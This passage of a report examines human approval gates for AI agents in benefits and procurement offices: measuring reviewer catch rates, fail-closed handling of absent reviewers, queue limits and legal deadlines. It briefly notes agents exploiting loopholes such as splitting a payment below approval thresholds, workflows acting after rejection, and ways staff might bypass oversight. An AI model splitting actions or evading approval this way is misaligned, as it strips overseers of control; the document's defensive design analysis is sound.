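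Green's critique therefore applies to any office that cannot show its reviewers catch errors. An office has a good answer if it measures the share of errors its reviewers catch and uses the agent less when that share is too low.

### Why a 98% approval rate proves nothing

If reviewers approve 98% of proposals, they reject 2.4 of the 120 each day. Very different situations can produce that rate.

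| What is happening | Wrong proposals per day | Errors caught per day | Wrong steps approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is wrong 2% of the time, and reviewers catch every error | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| The agent is wrong 9% of the time, and every rejection is right | 10.8 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| The agent is wrong 9% of the time, and reviewers reject at random | 10.8 | 0.2 | 10.6 |

The approval rate is informative only if the office also knows how often the agent is wrong. If 9% of the agent's proposals are wrong, reviewers who approve 98% of them must be missing at least 78% of the errors.

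IMDA advises organisations to audit their human oversight regularly. It suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how long they take, and which reviewers' decisions differ greatly from the norm. It treats a low override rate or a short response time as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, automation bias or fatigue. The gate already logs these figures, so collecting them takes little extra work, and they are useful for deciding where to look.

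Review times and rejection rates can both mislead if an office treats them as measures of quality. A review may take 40 seconds because the case was obvious, or 12 minutes because the reviewer was on the telephone. In the food-stamp experiment, the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so an office could not have told from response times that wrong suggestions were misleading people. A reviewer who rejects five times as many proposals as her colleagues may be careless, or she may be the only one who opens the telephone notes. Managers should read the files for the proposals she rejected before they correct her.

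If managers set targets for rejection rates or review times, reviewers can easily meet the targets without checking anything. A minimum rejection rate would encourage them to reject correct proposals, and a minimum review time would encourage them to leave the screen open without reading it.

### Ways to raise and measure the catch rate

#### Recording a view first

An official who writes down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation can't unknowingly adopt it. If the two differ, she has a reason to look at the case again.

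The food-stamp experiment gives a rough idea of how much recording a view first could help. Wrong chatbot suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions from 75% to 30%, so a method that fully preserved their own judgement would recover 45 percentage points. On hard questions it would recover only 9, because most caseworkers were wrong without the chatbot too. Recording a view first should therefore help most in cases that officials can judge well alone. It could also do harm if officials stick to a wrong first view when the agent is right.

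It also takes time. If it adds five minutes to each of 120 reviews, the office needs ten more hours a day, but its reviewers have only six to spare. Using it on one proposal in five would take two hours. The office would also have to hide the agent's recommendation. If reviewers see a file only when the agent has proposed a suspension, they can guess the recommendation, so the office should mix in some files for which the agent has proposed nothing.

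#### Asking for reasons both ways

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. Officials face similar extra effort when an approval screen requires reasons for rejecting a proposal but not for approving it, as the Home Office's immigration tool reportedly does.

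IMDA suggests that organisations can require a written justification for high-risk actions, whether the reviewer approves or rejects them. Both decisions would then take equal effort, though the experiment did not test whether this raises the catch rate. Reviewers may also paste in the agent's own reasons. The form could instead require the reviewer to name the document she opened and explain what in it supports her decision, which is harder to do without reading it. At one minute each, 120 of these answers a day would take two hours.

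Having the agent explain more is a less promising remedy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. IMDA warns that the reasoning an AI model displays may not faithfully explain what it did. Gosciak and colleagues think that quoting policy word for word could help because people can verify the quotations, and they are studying whether this works. IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short. This suits a busy reviewer, but a short request is more likely to leave out the telephone note. It should at least link to the list of documents that the agent did not read.

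#### Inserting known errors

The office can measure its catch rate directly by placing proposals it knows are wrong among the real ones. Suppose it inserts two a day for 20 working days, and reviewers reject 24 of the 40. The estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 60% from 30%, and the test takes only 24 minutes of review a day.

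Each of the five reviewers would see about eight test proposals a month, which is too few to judge individuals because the margin of error for one person would be roughly 34 points. Using the results to discipline staff would therefore be unfair, and would encourage them to spend their time spotting tests.

The inserted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. If they are all misspelt names, the office will learn only how well its reviewers spot misspelt names. For a better test, the office can take a closed case in which a document changed the outcome and have the agent prepare a proposal without that document. Staff should know tests take place but not which proposals are tests, since people may take more care when they know someone is watching. The gate must also stop every test proposal from reaching the executor, because a reviewer who misses the error will approve the proposal.

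#### Sampling approvals

A second official can re-examine a random sample of approvals. Magesh and colleagues mention a similar practice in American unemployment insurance, where federal and state quality teams review a random selection of eligibility decisions every quarter.

In the benefits office, reviewers who catch 60% of errors and reject no correct proposals would approve about 114 proposals a day, of which 4.3, or 3.8%, would be wrong. A second official who checks one approval in ten, at 12 minutes each, would spend about 2.3 hours a day on it. If she also catches only 60% of errors, she will find about five wrong approvals a month and estimate the error rate at 2.3%, below the actual 3.8%. She therefore needs more time per case than the first reviewer and should read the whole file. She should also reach her own decision before she learns what the first reviewer decided, or she may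 defer to that reviewer instead of the agent.

The same official should examine some rejections, because nothing else in the arrangement shows how many correct proposals the reviewers refuse. When a step takes effect later, such as a suspension from 1 May, she can do her check before that date, and the office can withdraw a wrong approval before it affects anyone.

#### Acting on the result

Measuring the catch rate only when the agent starts work would miss any later decline. The German officials told Schmitz and colleagues that compliance units usually become involved at particular events, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and that governance is generally not continuous after these units give approval. A reviewer's attention can fade without any such event, so the office needs to repeat its tests and decide in advance what it will do if the results are poor.

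Suppose an agency has accepted that 4.3 wrong steps a day will get past review, then finds that its reviewers now catch only 30% of errors. To get back to 4.3, it could improve the agent until its error rate falls from 9% to about 5%, or cut the number of proposals from 120 to about 68 a day and have officials prepare the other cases themselves. The agency could make the second change immediately. Reviewers would then have about 21 minutes per proposal instead of 12, which may also raise the catch rate.

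## What the system does when no authorised reviewer can be reached

Testing reviewers and giving them more time per proposal helps only if a reviewer is available. If none is, the approval gate blocks the proposed step. The office still has to decide whom to contact, how long to wait, and what the agent should do in the meantime.

### When a reviewer counts as available

```
a reviewer is available for a proposal only if ALL of these are true:
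    she is on duty before the deadline
    she has authority for this kind of step
    she has no conflict of interest in this case
    she has enough review time left before the deadline
```

The deadline is the last moment when the decision can still have its intended effect. For a suspension from 1 May, the deadline is 30 April, when the benefits office prepares the May payments.

Software can check the first three conditions against the duty roster and the reviewer register. The fourth needs a calculation. For example, if a reviewer has six hours of review time before the deadline and 25 proposals ahead of this one, at 12 minutes each, she will finish those in five hours and have time for this one. If she has 30 ahead, they will take all six hours, so she is unavailable for this proposal even though she is at her desk.

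Whether a reviewer is available therefore depends on the proposal as well as the person. All five reviewers may be on duty while none is available for a particular case. The right response depends on why no reviewer is available.

| Cause | How the software can tell | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed notification | The reviewer is on duty but has not opened the proposal | Contact her another way |
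| Leave | The duty roster shows her as away | Send the proposal to her delegate |
| Vacant post | The register lists nobody in the post | Use other reviewers and fill the post |
| Expired delegation | The end date in the register has passed | Ask for a new delegation, and use other reviewers until then |
| Overloaded queue | The waiting work exceeds the review time before the deadline | Add reviewers or slow the agent |
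| Failed identity system | The gate cannot confirm who anyone is | Hold everything and repair the system |

Software that treats all six situations as "no response" will often apply the wrong remedy. For example, passing an overloaded reviewer's proposals to her delegate may overload the delegate too. When the identity system fails, every reviewer may be at her desk but unable to approve anything. Staff may then want to share a working login or ask a technician to switch off the identity check, but either would leave the office unable to prove who had approved what.

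### The fail-closed procedure

The table applies the procedure to the proposed suspension of the man whose medical form is overdue. The intervals are illustrative.

| Step | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 2 April | The gate stores the proposal, and the man's payment continues |
| Notify | 2 April, with a reminder after two working days | The gate alerts the reviewer, then tries a second channel |
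| Try the named delegate | After five working days | The gate checks that the delegate is available and sends her the proposal |
| Escalate | After eight working days | The proposal goes to an official with equal or greater authority over disability suspensions |
| Expire | 30 April | The proposal ends without effect, and the case returns to an official's work list |
| Record | Throughout | The log shows whom the gate contacted, when, and why each person was unavailable |

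An office should set these intervals by working backwards from the deadline. If a tender closes tomorrow, all the steps have to fit into a few hours.

The hold has to exist in the gate rather than in the agent's running session, because the session may end before anyone responds. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes one AWS service where a session ends after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer stops it from answering health checks. AWS therefore advises developers to run such waits in the background.

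AWS suggests sending an unanswered request to secondary reviewers, then perhaps to management. In a public body, however, a department head may outrank the reviewer and still have no delegation to suspend a disability payment, so the gate should send the request to the next person in the register rather than the next person up the organisation chart.

By the end of this procedure, three people may have the same proposal. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs AI agents and passes their requests to people, compares two ways of matching answers to requests. If the software keeps a single slot for the "current request", a person's answer can apply to a request she never saw. If each request has its own identifier, the software can refuse an answer to a request that somebody has already settled. The benefits office needs identifiers because otherwise the delegate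 could reject the suspension on Tuesday and the original reviewer could approve it when she returns on Wednesday.

### What must never happen

Neither the agent that proposed the step nor any other agent may approve it, however long the wait, but an office could allow this by accident. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture in which a task specifies a capability, such as summarising a case, and the system chooses a model, tool or person to provide it. If that provider fails, the system can select another. If an office defined "approve a suspension" as such a capability, the system might replace an absent official with a language model. The system excludes unauthorised providers before it ranks the rest, so the office can prevent this by authorising only named officials to approve suspensions.

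The system must not treat silence as consent either, or it would approve every proposal that arrived while the reviewer was on holiday. The same thing can happen less openly when an office reclassifies actions. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may take while notifying an operator, and those that need approval. If a short-staffed office moves suspensions from the approval tier to the notification tier, they will go ahead unless somebody objects in time.

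A reviewer who is about to go on leave might also want to approve future suspensions in advance. AWS describes "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it proceed without further approval from her. It advises keeping each grant narrow and never approving all future actions of one type. Even a narrow grant is unsuitable for suspensions, because the reviewer would approve them before anyone had read the files.

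When the official who can approve a large payment is away, nobody may split the payment into amounts that the reviewers on duty can approve. An agent could do this without dishonest intent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve a goal. The gate should therefore add up the payments in related proposals, even when different reviewers handle them.

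### Ending a proposal or keeping it on hold

Published designs differ on what should happen when an approval request times out. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company SuperAgentX AI that either terminates the action or keeps it on hold, depending on how the organisation configures it. The system's policy engine passed all nine of its correctness tests, which checked whether it allowed a request, denied it or sent it for approval. None of the tests covered a timeout.

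Sharma and Shah treat an unavailable human as a failure that the organisation's policy must explicitly address, through a timeout, another approver, a safe fallback or termination. In their architecture, escalation pauses a task, which can later resume, while termination is final. The architecture is a proposal without performance results, so it provides useful terms for these options but no evidence of which works better.

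AWS recommends a timeout for every approval, because otherwise the agent may stall indefinitely. When the timeout expires, the fallback it describes is typically to block the operation. Yet four of the five systems tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait without a limit. The argument for waiting is that denying a proposal after a timeout makes the decision for the reviewer. Another option is to wait without a limit but send one reminder. In case handling, one reminder is not enough, because the proposal could sit unread for months, and the delay to the claimant matters more than the stalled agent.

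*Right to History* (2026) describes a system that records and controls agents' actions and treats a timeout as a rejection. This blocks the step but makes the record misleading, because nobody rejected anything. An office that used such a log to study its reviewers would count their absences as careful checks. The system also takes a fifth of the agent's reserved resources after each rejection, so timeouts during an official's leave would use up the agent's budget.

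The record should distinguish requests that nobody answered from requests that an official refused. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, has separate states for tasks awaiting approval and tasks that have timed out. Its "rejected" state means that the agent declined the task, so a public body would have to add a state for an official's refusal.

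For most proposals, the best choice is to hold them until a fixed date and then let them expire, because their evidence goes out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an approved invoice whose supplier is later blocked, which makes the approval unusable. The same can happen to a proposal that nobody has approved. If the agent searched for the man's form on 2 April, the result is no basis for suspending him in June, and the agent should search again before making a new proposal.

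New information can also end the wait early. In Fatmi's design, an approval, a rejection, a timeout or a change in the recorded situation can resolve a deferred action. If the man's form arrives on 10 April, the gate should prompt an official to withdraw the proposal rather than keep seeking approval.

When a proposal expires, the case must stay open. If a proposed first payment expires, the claimant gets nothing, much as if she had been refused, but she has no decision to appeal. The gate should therefore warn an official well before such a proposal expires and, if it does expire, put the case at the top of the official's work list.

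### Why the queue does not recover

Each reviewer in the benefits office has six hours a day and needs 12 minutes per proposal, so she can clear 30. The agent produces 120 a day. The number left waiting each evening follows from a simple rule, in which the queue can't fall below zero:

```
waiting tonight = waiting last night + new proposals − proposals reviewers can clear
```

| Reviewers on duty | Proposals they can clear | Daily change in the backlog | Time to clear a backlog of 30 |
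|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 30 fewer | 1 day |
| 4 | 120 | None | Never |
| 3 | 90 | 30 more | Never, and it grows |

The office's four reviewers can check 120 proposals a day, which is as many as the agent makes. If one of them is ill for a day, 30 proposals are left over. The reviewers have no spare time to clear this backlog, so it remains until the office adds a reviewer or the agent makes fewer proposals. If one reviewer is away for ten working days, the backlog reaches 300, and every later proposal waits about two and a half days.

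Quiet days do not always make up for busy ones. Suppose 100 proposals arrive on some days and 140 on others, so that the average is still 120. On a busy day, the backlog grows by 20. On a quiet day, the four reviewers have time for 20 more reviews, but they can use it only if there is a backlog. Some of that time therefore goes unused, and the backlog tends to grow over the long run.

Five reviewers have less spare capacity than the table suggests. If each is away 15% of the time for leave, illness or training, an average of 4.25 are on duty, and they can clear about 128 proposals a day. That leaves room for only seven or eight extra reviews, so a backlog of 30 takes about four days to clear. If absences are unrelated, three or fewer reviewers are on duty about one day in six. But absences tend to cluster in school holidays or when flu is spreading, so some weeks will be much worse.

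The reviewers may also hide the problem by working faster. If three of them try to clear all 120 proposals, they have nine minutes for each instead of 12. No backlog builds up, but they may be catching a smaller share of the errors.

### Slowing the agent down

When reviewers cannot keep up, further proposals wait in the queue, and reviewers have to look again at files that have changed in the meantime. If the agent immediately resubmits expired proposals, it can fill the queue with cases that were already there. The agent should therefore stop submitting proposals once the queue reaches a set limit.

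The limit should depend on who is on duty. If it is set at two days' work, the limit for three reviewers is 180 proposals, which the office would reach after six days from an empty queue. After that, the agent could submit only as many proposals as the reviewers clear, or 90 a day. The other 30 cases each day would remain in the office's ordinary list of open cases, where managers must be able to see them and choose the most urgent.

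Some published designs contain parts of this mechanism. Sharma and Shah's system allocates human review slots as a resource, alongside computing capacity. It also includes *backpressure*, in which an overloaded part of a system slows the parts that feed it. An office could connect the two, so that a shortage of review slots slows the agent.

Pan and Hou's system, in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), lets the agent move on to other tasks while a proposal waits. This is sensible when one reviewer is late, because a single proposal should not hold up the others. But without a limit on the queue, the agent would keep adding to it when nobody is reviewing. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue to detect when reviews are accumulating. An alarm is useful, but a limit still works when nobody is there to respond.

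### What official advice requires

The Government of Canada's guide on agents gives the most specific advice on absence. It tells departments to make a named role answerable for each agent's actions and monitoring, to write down where staff should escalate problems, and to appoint a delegate for absences and handovers. Departments should update these appointments as people change jobs, and have a clear way to pause or deactivate an agent when it is uncertain who owns it. When an owner leaves, the department must pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless it has explicitly transferred responsibility to someone else.

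These rules concern the agent's owner, the official responsible for the agent as a whole, who may not be the person approving its proposals. An office needs a delegate for each role. If the owner leaves and five reviewers remain, the reviewers can still judge individual suspensions, but nobody is responsible for noticing that the agent has started to make more mistakes.

The Canadian guide also calls for "resourced" checkpoints. Departments should plan how much oversight an agent will need and how they will pay for it. The plan should address reviewer fatigue and keep working as agent use grows. An office with four reviewers for 120 proposals would struggle to meet this standard, since its plan works only when no reviewer is ill. The guide also calls for a stop mechanism outside the agent. This matters here because a faulty agent may ignore the limit on its queue.

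The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that agents should fail safe by stopping and escalating when a situation is uncertain. This advice only partly covers an absent reviewer, because the agent may be certain about the case and still have nobody to approve the step. The agent can still stop, but escalation achieves nothing if nobody receives it.

The same agencies recommend *graceful degradation*, meaning that a system keeps some of its functions when others fail. While no reviewer is available, the benefits agent could still search records and list claims with missing documents, since neither action needs approval. An official could use those lists to work on urgent cases without a proposal from the agent.

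### Officials who say review is unaffordable

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He blamed cutbacks, which have left the department without the staff and contract support to do it, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, which is roughly Level 3 on the Canadian scale.

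Rojas also proposed limiting agents to minimal privileges and a minimal role. They would run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and isolated them properly. The agency would then monitor its networks and tools continuously.

These measures suit IT security, which is his field. Minimal privileges limit the damage an agent can do, and monitoring can reveal that it has contacted a system it should not use. But neither would reveal that a claimant missed a deadline because he was in hospital. If the agent suspended his payment through the right system with the right permissions, network monitoring would not detect a problem.

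Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, is more concerned about the volume of work than about cuts. According to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, the agency that oversees commercial lorries and buses handles about 500,000 inspections a year and suspects that many fraudulent carriers escape them. Saini wants AI agents to request documents from carriers and take over other low-risk tasks. He sees no option but to take the human out of the loop for such uses, because otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor".

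By a rough calculation, he would save the work of about 76 reviewers. If every inspection led to one proposal and each review took 12 minutes, the agency would need 100,000 hours of review a year, and a reviewer who spends six hours a day on this for 220 days provides 1,320 hours. The real number would probably be lower, because many inspections would not lead to a consequential step. Even 76 reviewers would be expensive, but a national government could pay for them if it thought the checks were worth the money.

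Saini also acknowledged that government has to explain and justify its decisions, and suggested handing over only "benign decisions". That suggestion may be closer to the propose-only arrangement than it sounds, because an agent can already send a carrier a voluntary question without approval under that arrangement, but not a binding request.

Other officials disagree with both men. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supports keeping humans in the loop and compared using AI to giving a child a gun, since "you are still responsible for the consequences". At the same conference where Saini spoke, an Energy Department official said her department would never remove people from the process. These statements of principle do not explain how an agency with too few reviewers should get through its queue.

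The shortage is real. FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts* reports a net loss of nearly 265,000 federal workers since January 2025. In it, the technology chief of the National Nuclear Security Administration says he would use efficiency gains to reduce staff. An office that does this should count reviewers separately from the staff whose work the agent has taken over. If it cuts one of five reviewers because the agent drafts the suspensions, the remaining four can never clear a backlog.

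An agency without enough reviewers can use the agent for fewer cases, limit it to searches and drafts, or decide openly that some steps no longer need approval. Rojas and Saini in effect argue for the third option. That option is legitimate for low-risk steps if the agency chooses it in advance for each kind of step, rather than by default when its reviewers are away.

### When everyone is absent at once

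A delegate cannot help if she is absent for the same reason as the reviewer. In 2025 the US government shut down for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November, because Congress had not approved funding. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that about 750,000 federal employees could be furloughed each day. US law generally bars furloughed staff from working, even as volunteers, except in emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. A furloughed official could therefore not have logged in from home to approve a few urgent cases, and her delegate in the same unit would often have been furloughed too.

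The shutdown shows how an office can lose its reviewers, though it did not test how an approval gate works without them. The benefits office can still use the shutdown's length to plan. Forty-three days contain about 30 working days. If the agent kept producing 120 proposals a day, 3,600 would be waiting when the reviewers returned. Together, the five reviewers can clear 30 more proposals a day than arrive, so they would need 120 working days, about six months, to catch up. A limit on the queue would prevent most of this backlog of proposals, but the cases themselves would still be waiting.

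#### Emergency approval

Some steps can't wait for the reviewers to return, and the power to take them in an emergency should go to a person rather than the agent. Raghav and colleagues give an example from the gas industry in which an agent may stop a transfer of liquefied natural gas on its own when validated sensors detect a leak, but needs a supervisor's approval to restart it. This makes sense there because stopping is nearly always the safer choice. In a benefits office, however, stopping a payment may be the most harmful thing the agent could do, and starting one commits public money.

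That person needs the power before the emergency begins. An office could set the following rules:

- **Duty officers.** The office names several in advance, preferably from different sites or teams. Each has a written delegation and training on the agent, and the office has established that they may work during a shutdown.
- **Scope.** They may approve only steps that prevent serious harm before normal review resumes, such as a first payment to someone with no income. They may not suspend a payment, exclude a bidder or end a contract under this power.
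- **Limits.** The power covers up to €1,000 per case and ends as soon as a regular reviewer is available.
- **Later review.** A second official examines every emergency approval within two working days of the reviewers' return.

American procurement law similarly lets an agency complete the written justification after it awards a contract, if unusual and compelling urgency led it to buy without full competition. The contracting officer still needs authority at the time of the award.

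Later review can correct a mistake and recover some money, but it cannot make an emergency approval as safe as a normal one. It can also show whether the office is misusing emergency approvals. If duty officers approve payments every Friday because the reviewers are busy, the office has a staffing problem and should hire another reviewer.

### Testing an empty office

An office can test whether its gate fails closed by making all reviewers unavailable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend *chaos testing*, in which staff deliberately cause failures to see how a system responds. The benefits office can run this test with invented claimants in a test copy of its systems.

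| What staff do | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Mark every reviewer and delegate as absent | Proposals stay on hold, then expire, and no step takes effect |
| Switch off the identity system | The gate accepts no approvals, and the executor carries out no step that needs one |
| Answer a proposal after it has expired | The gate refuses the answer |
| Reject a proposal and restart the software | The step still does not happen |
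| Let the agent run until the queue is full | The agent stops submitting proposals |
| Bring one reviewer back | She sees the most urgent proposals first |

Staff should check the payment system as well as the approval screen, because the two may not match. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of whether agents act after an approval and stop after a rejection. Four publicly available workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, carried out the protected action after a person had rejected it. Seven of 300 paired approvals remained unfinished, and two toolkits for building agents, CrewAI and Google's ADK, lost approved work under some conditions. A drill that tested only whether the "reject" button worked would have missed all of these faults.

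The office should also hold a drill with its staff, because a test copy can't show how people behave. For one afternoon, the reviewers do not respond, and managers record how long a proposal takes to reach a delegate who can act on it. They also look for workarounds, such as a colleague who offers to approve cases under someone else's login. One official stays outside the drill to deal with urgent cases and to end the drill if necessary.

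About 60 proposals would arrive during a half-day drill. Staff should sort them by the action each one proposed, because delaying a first payment leaves a claimant without income, while delaying a suspension does not.

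## What should apply to people and suppliers while a decision waits

The *interim position* is what applies to a person or supplier while a proposal is on hold. The man with the overdue medical form still receives his €800 a month, but a claimant waiting for an emergency payment may be unable to buy food.

If nobody chooses an interim position, everything stays as it was before the agent made its proposal. This usually protects people who already have a payment, a licence or a contract, but does not help people still asking for one.

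### Who bears the delay

The deadlines in this table come from American, French and EU law, and other countries set different ones.

| Step on hold | Who bears the delay | Suitable interim position | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a benefit | The public purse, and the claimant if she must later repay the money | The payment continues | Usually none for the office, though the claimant may have a right to notice |
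| Grant an emergency payment | The claimant | A small advance, under a rule an official approved beforehand | Seven days for urgent US food assistance |
| Refuse a licence | The applicant, and the public if the licence takes effect by default | The applicant may not start yet | A period fixed in advance, after which silence may grant the licence |
| Grant a licence | The applicant, who loses income | An old licence continues during a renewal | The same period, after which silence may grant or refuse the licence |
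| Exclude a bidder | The buyer and the other bidders | The firm stays in the tender, and the buyer signs nothing | No general one, but the buyer must decide before the award |
| Pay an invoice | The supplier | The buyer pays the part that nobody disputes | Usually 30 days in the EU, after which interest is due |

Even a delay in approving a suspension can hurt the claimant. If the office was entitled to suspend the man's payment and the proposal waits three months, he receives €2,400 that he may have to pay back. An office should decide in advance whether it will recover money that it paid only because its reviewers were away.

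Keeping a flagged bidder in the tender is sensible because most flags may be false, but while the decision waits, the buyer cannot sign a contract and the other firms have to keep their prices open. Paying the undisputed part of an invoice still needs an official's approval, but the official can give it without settling the dispute.

### Stopping welfare before a hearing

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) set the rule for what happens in the meantime when a state wants to end someone's welfare payments. The case concerned New York City, where a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed it with them and then recommended termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the record, and could submit a written statement. If that official also agreed, payments stopped immediately. The recipient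 could get a full hearing only after that, and would receive the missed payments if they won.

Three officials might therefore have considered a case before the money stopped, more than most approval gates would require. The court still held, by five votes to three, that the city had to offer a hearing before ending aid. Its main reason was that ending aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

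The hearing could be informal. The recipient needed notice of the reasons, a chance to speak to the decision-maker in person and to question witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the decision under review, and had to give reasons.

A reviewer's approval does not replace a hearing, because the claimant has not had a chance to answer the file, however carefully the reviewer reads it. Where *Goldberg* applies and the claimant asks for a hearing, the payment has to continue until the hearing is over, even if a reviewer has already approved the termination.

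The judgment gives suppliers much less protection, because the court contrasted welfare recipients with blacklisted government contractors, who do not usually depend on the government for their next meal. It may also not protect the man with the disability payment. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the court allowed the government to stop Social Security disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits do not depend on financial need and the medical evidence is mostly written. If his payment were like those benefits, the US Constitution would not require an office to keep paying him until a hearing.

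The majority in *Goldberg* accepted that prior hearings would cost money, and that the state could probably not recover payments to ineligible people, who would be too poor to repay them. It thought prompt hearings and good use of staff could reduce the expense. Justice Black, who dissented, predicted that if officials could not easily stop payments, they would investigate exhaustively before starting them, leaving new applicants destitute in the meantime. He offered no evidence, but the incentive is real, and a rule that protects current recipients can make applicants wait longer.

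### Seven days for food assistance

Applicants have no payment to continue, so the law often protects them with a deadline. Under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), the main American food programme, eligible households must receive benefits within 30 days of applying, or within seven days if they qualify for expedited service, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. The seven days include weekends and holidays, according to *Expedited Services*, a Montana DPHHS manual for state staff. If an agent submits a proposal on a Friday evening before a long weekend, nearly half of the seven days may pass before a reviewer sees it.

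States can meet such a short deadline because they check less at first. Under Washington State Legislature's *WAC 388-406-0015*, the state needs to verify only the applicant's identity before the first payment and can postpone the other checks. State of Connecticut's *Expedited Service* tells staff to complete all the requirements before they pay for later months. It also tells them to verify what they can in the time available, but not to delay benefits once they have taken the minimum steps.

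Many states still miss the deadlines. USDA Food and Nutrition Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Application Processing Timeliness* covers 53 state and territorial agencies, whose on-time rates ranged from 97% in Wisconsin to 60% in Guam. Only Wisconsin, Idaho and Nevada reached 95%, the rate the federal government considers acceptable. The figures include some delays that applicants caused, such as by missing an interview, so they are not a strict measure of how often agencies broke the rules.

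Alaska's recent record is much worse. Fowler (2026), in *Advocates Appeal in Alaska SNAP Delay Lawsuit*, reports that the state processed only 25% of expedited applications on time between October 2025 and March 2026. Fowler writes for the lawyers suing Alaska, but the figure comes from the state's own report.

Those applicants may be unable to enforce the deadline. KYUK's *Federal judge sides with state in Alaskans’ lawsuit over SNAP delays* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in May that the SNAP statutes give individuals no right to sue over late processing. The ruling also ended the state's duty to report its progress to the court. The plaintiffs appealed in September. Unless they win, or succeed in state court, an Alaskan still waiting on the eighth day has neither a payment nor a decision to appeal, and cannot force the state to act faster.

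### When an official's silence becomes a decision

Many legal systems specify what happens when officials miss the deadline for deciding an application. The law may treat the application as refused (*deemed refusal*), which at least gives the applicant something to challenge, or as granted (*tacit approval*).

The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Services Directive, uses tacit approval for many of the permits that service businesses need. An authority must set a deadline for its decision in advance, and Article 13(4) grants the permit if the authority does not respond in time. Member states can make other arrangements if an overriding public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties, justifies them.

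France applies the idea more widely. Two months of official silence used to mean refusal, but a 2013 reform changed this to acceptance, according to *Loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013* (2013), a summary by the Paris hospital authority, AP-HP. *Silence vaut acceptation*, a guide from the French bar council (Conseil national des barreaux), counts several hundred exceptions. According to the Assemblée nationale, these include requests for money and cases involving national security or public order. The French government's *Décret no 2015-1461 du 10 novembre 2015* (2015) adds a list of local-authority procedures in which silence means refusal. When an authority acknowledges an application, it must tell the applicant what silence will mean.

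An approval gate can accidentally trigger a rule that treats an authority's silence as acceptance. Suppose such a rule applies to a complete permit application that a French town receives from a firm on 1 March. On 10 April the town's AI agent finds that the firm's insurance has lapsed and proposes a refusal. The only authorised reviewer is on leave, so the proposal is still on hold when the deadline passes on 1 May, and the firm gets its permit. Although the gate worked as designed, the town has approved an application that its agent advised it to refuse and that no official considered.

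The reverse can happen with a request for money. If the agent proposes approving it and the proposal stays on hold for two months, the request is refused by law, even though the only assessment on file was favourable. In both cases the gate's log would show "on hold", which would misstate the applicant's legal position.

A fail-closed gate stops the software from acting without approval, but the law may still grant or refuse an application if nobody decides it in time. For each kind of application, the gate therefore needs to store the legal deadline and the effect of missing it, as well as the proposal's own expiry date. It can then put a proposed refusal near the top of the queue when missing the deadline would automatically grant a risky permit.

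Extending the deadline is only a partial solution. The Services Directive allows one extension, and only when the complexity of the case justifies it, so a reviewer's absence is not a sufficient reason. The authority must notify the applicant of the extension and the reasons for it before the original period ends. Because an extension changes the applicant's legal position, an official has to approve it, and the agent cannot extend the deadline on its own when no official is available.

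If the town notices its mistake later, it may be able to withdraw the permit. French law generally allows four months to withdraw an unlawful decision that gave someone rights. By then the firm may have hired staff and opened.

### When a citizen's silence becomes a decision

Public bodies have also built systems that turn a claimant's failure to reply into a finding against her. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced one called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants said about their work with the wages employers reported, and when it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply, or 14 if they corresponded on paper. If they missed the deadline, the system issued a default determination, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in a lawsuit over it.

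The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", because it followed fixed logic trees. It was dangerous because each stage could automatically trigger the next. In a later opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described a chain from the flag to the questionnaire, the determination, the notice and the collection of the money, including from wages and tax refunds. Employees could carry out most of these stages, but the system could also complete them without employees.

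Claimants who replied could still be found to have committed fraud if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to a 2023 appeals court ruling published by FindLaw. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), Midpage's summary of an earlier ruling, adds that the questionnaires did not explain why the system had flagged the claimant, and that the penalty was four times the disputed amount.

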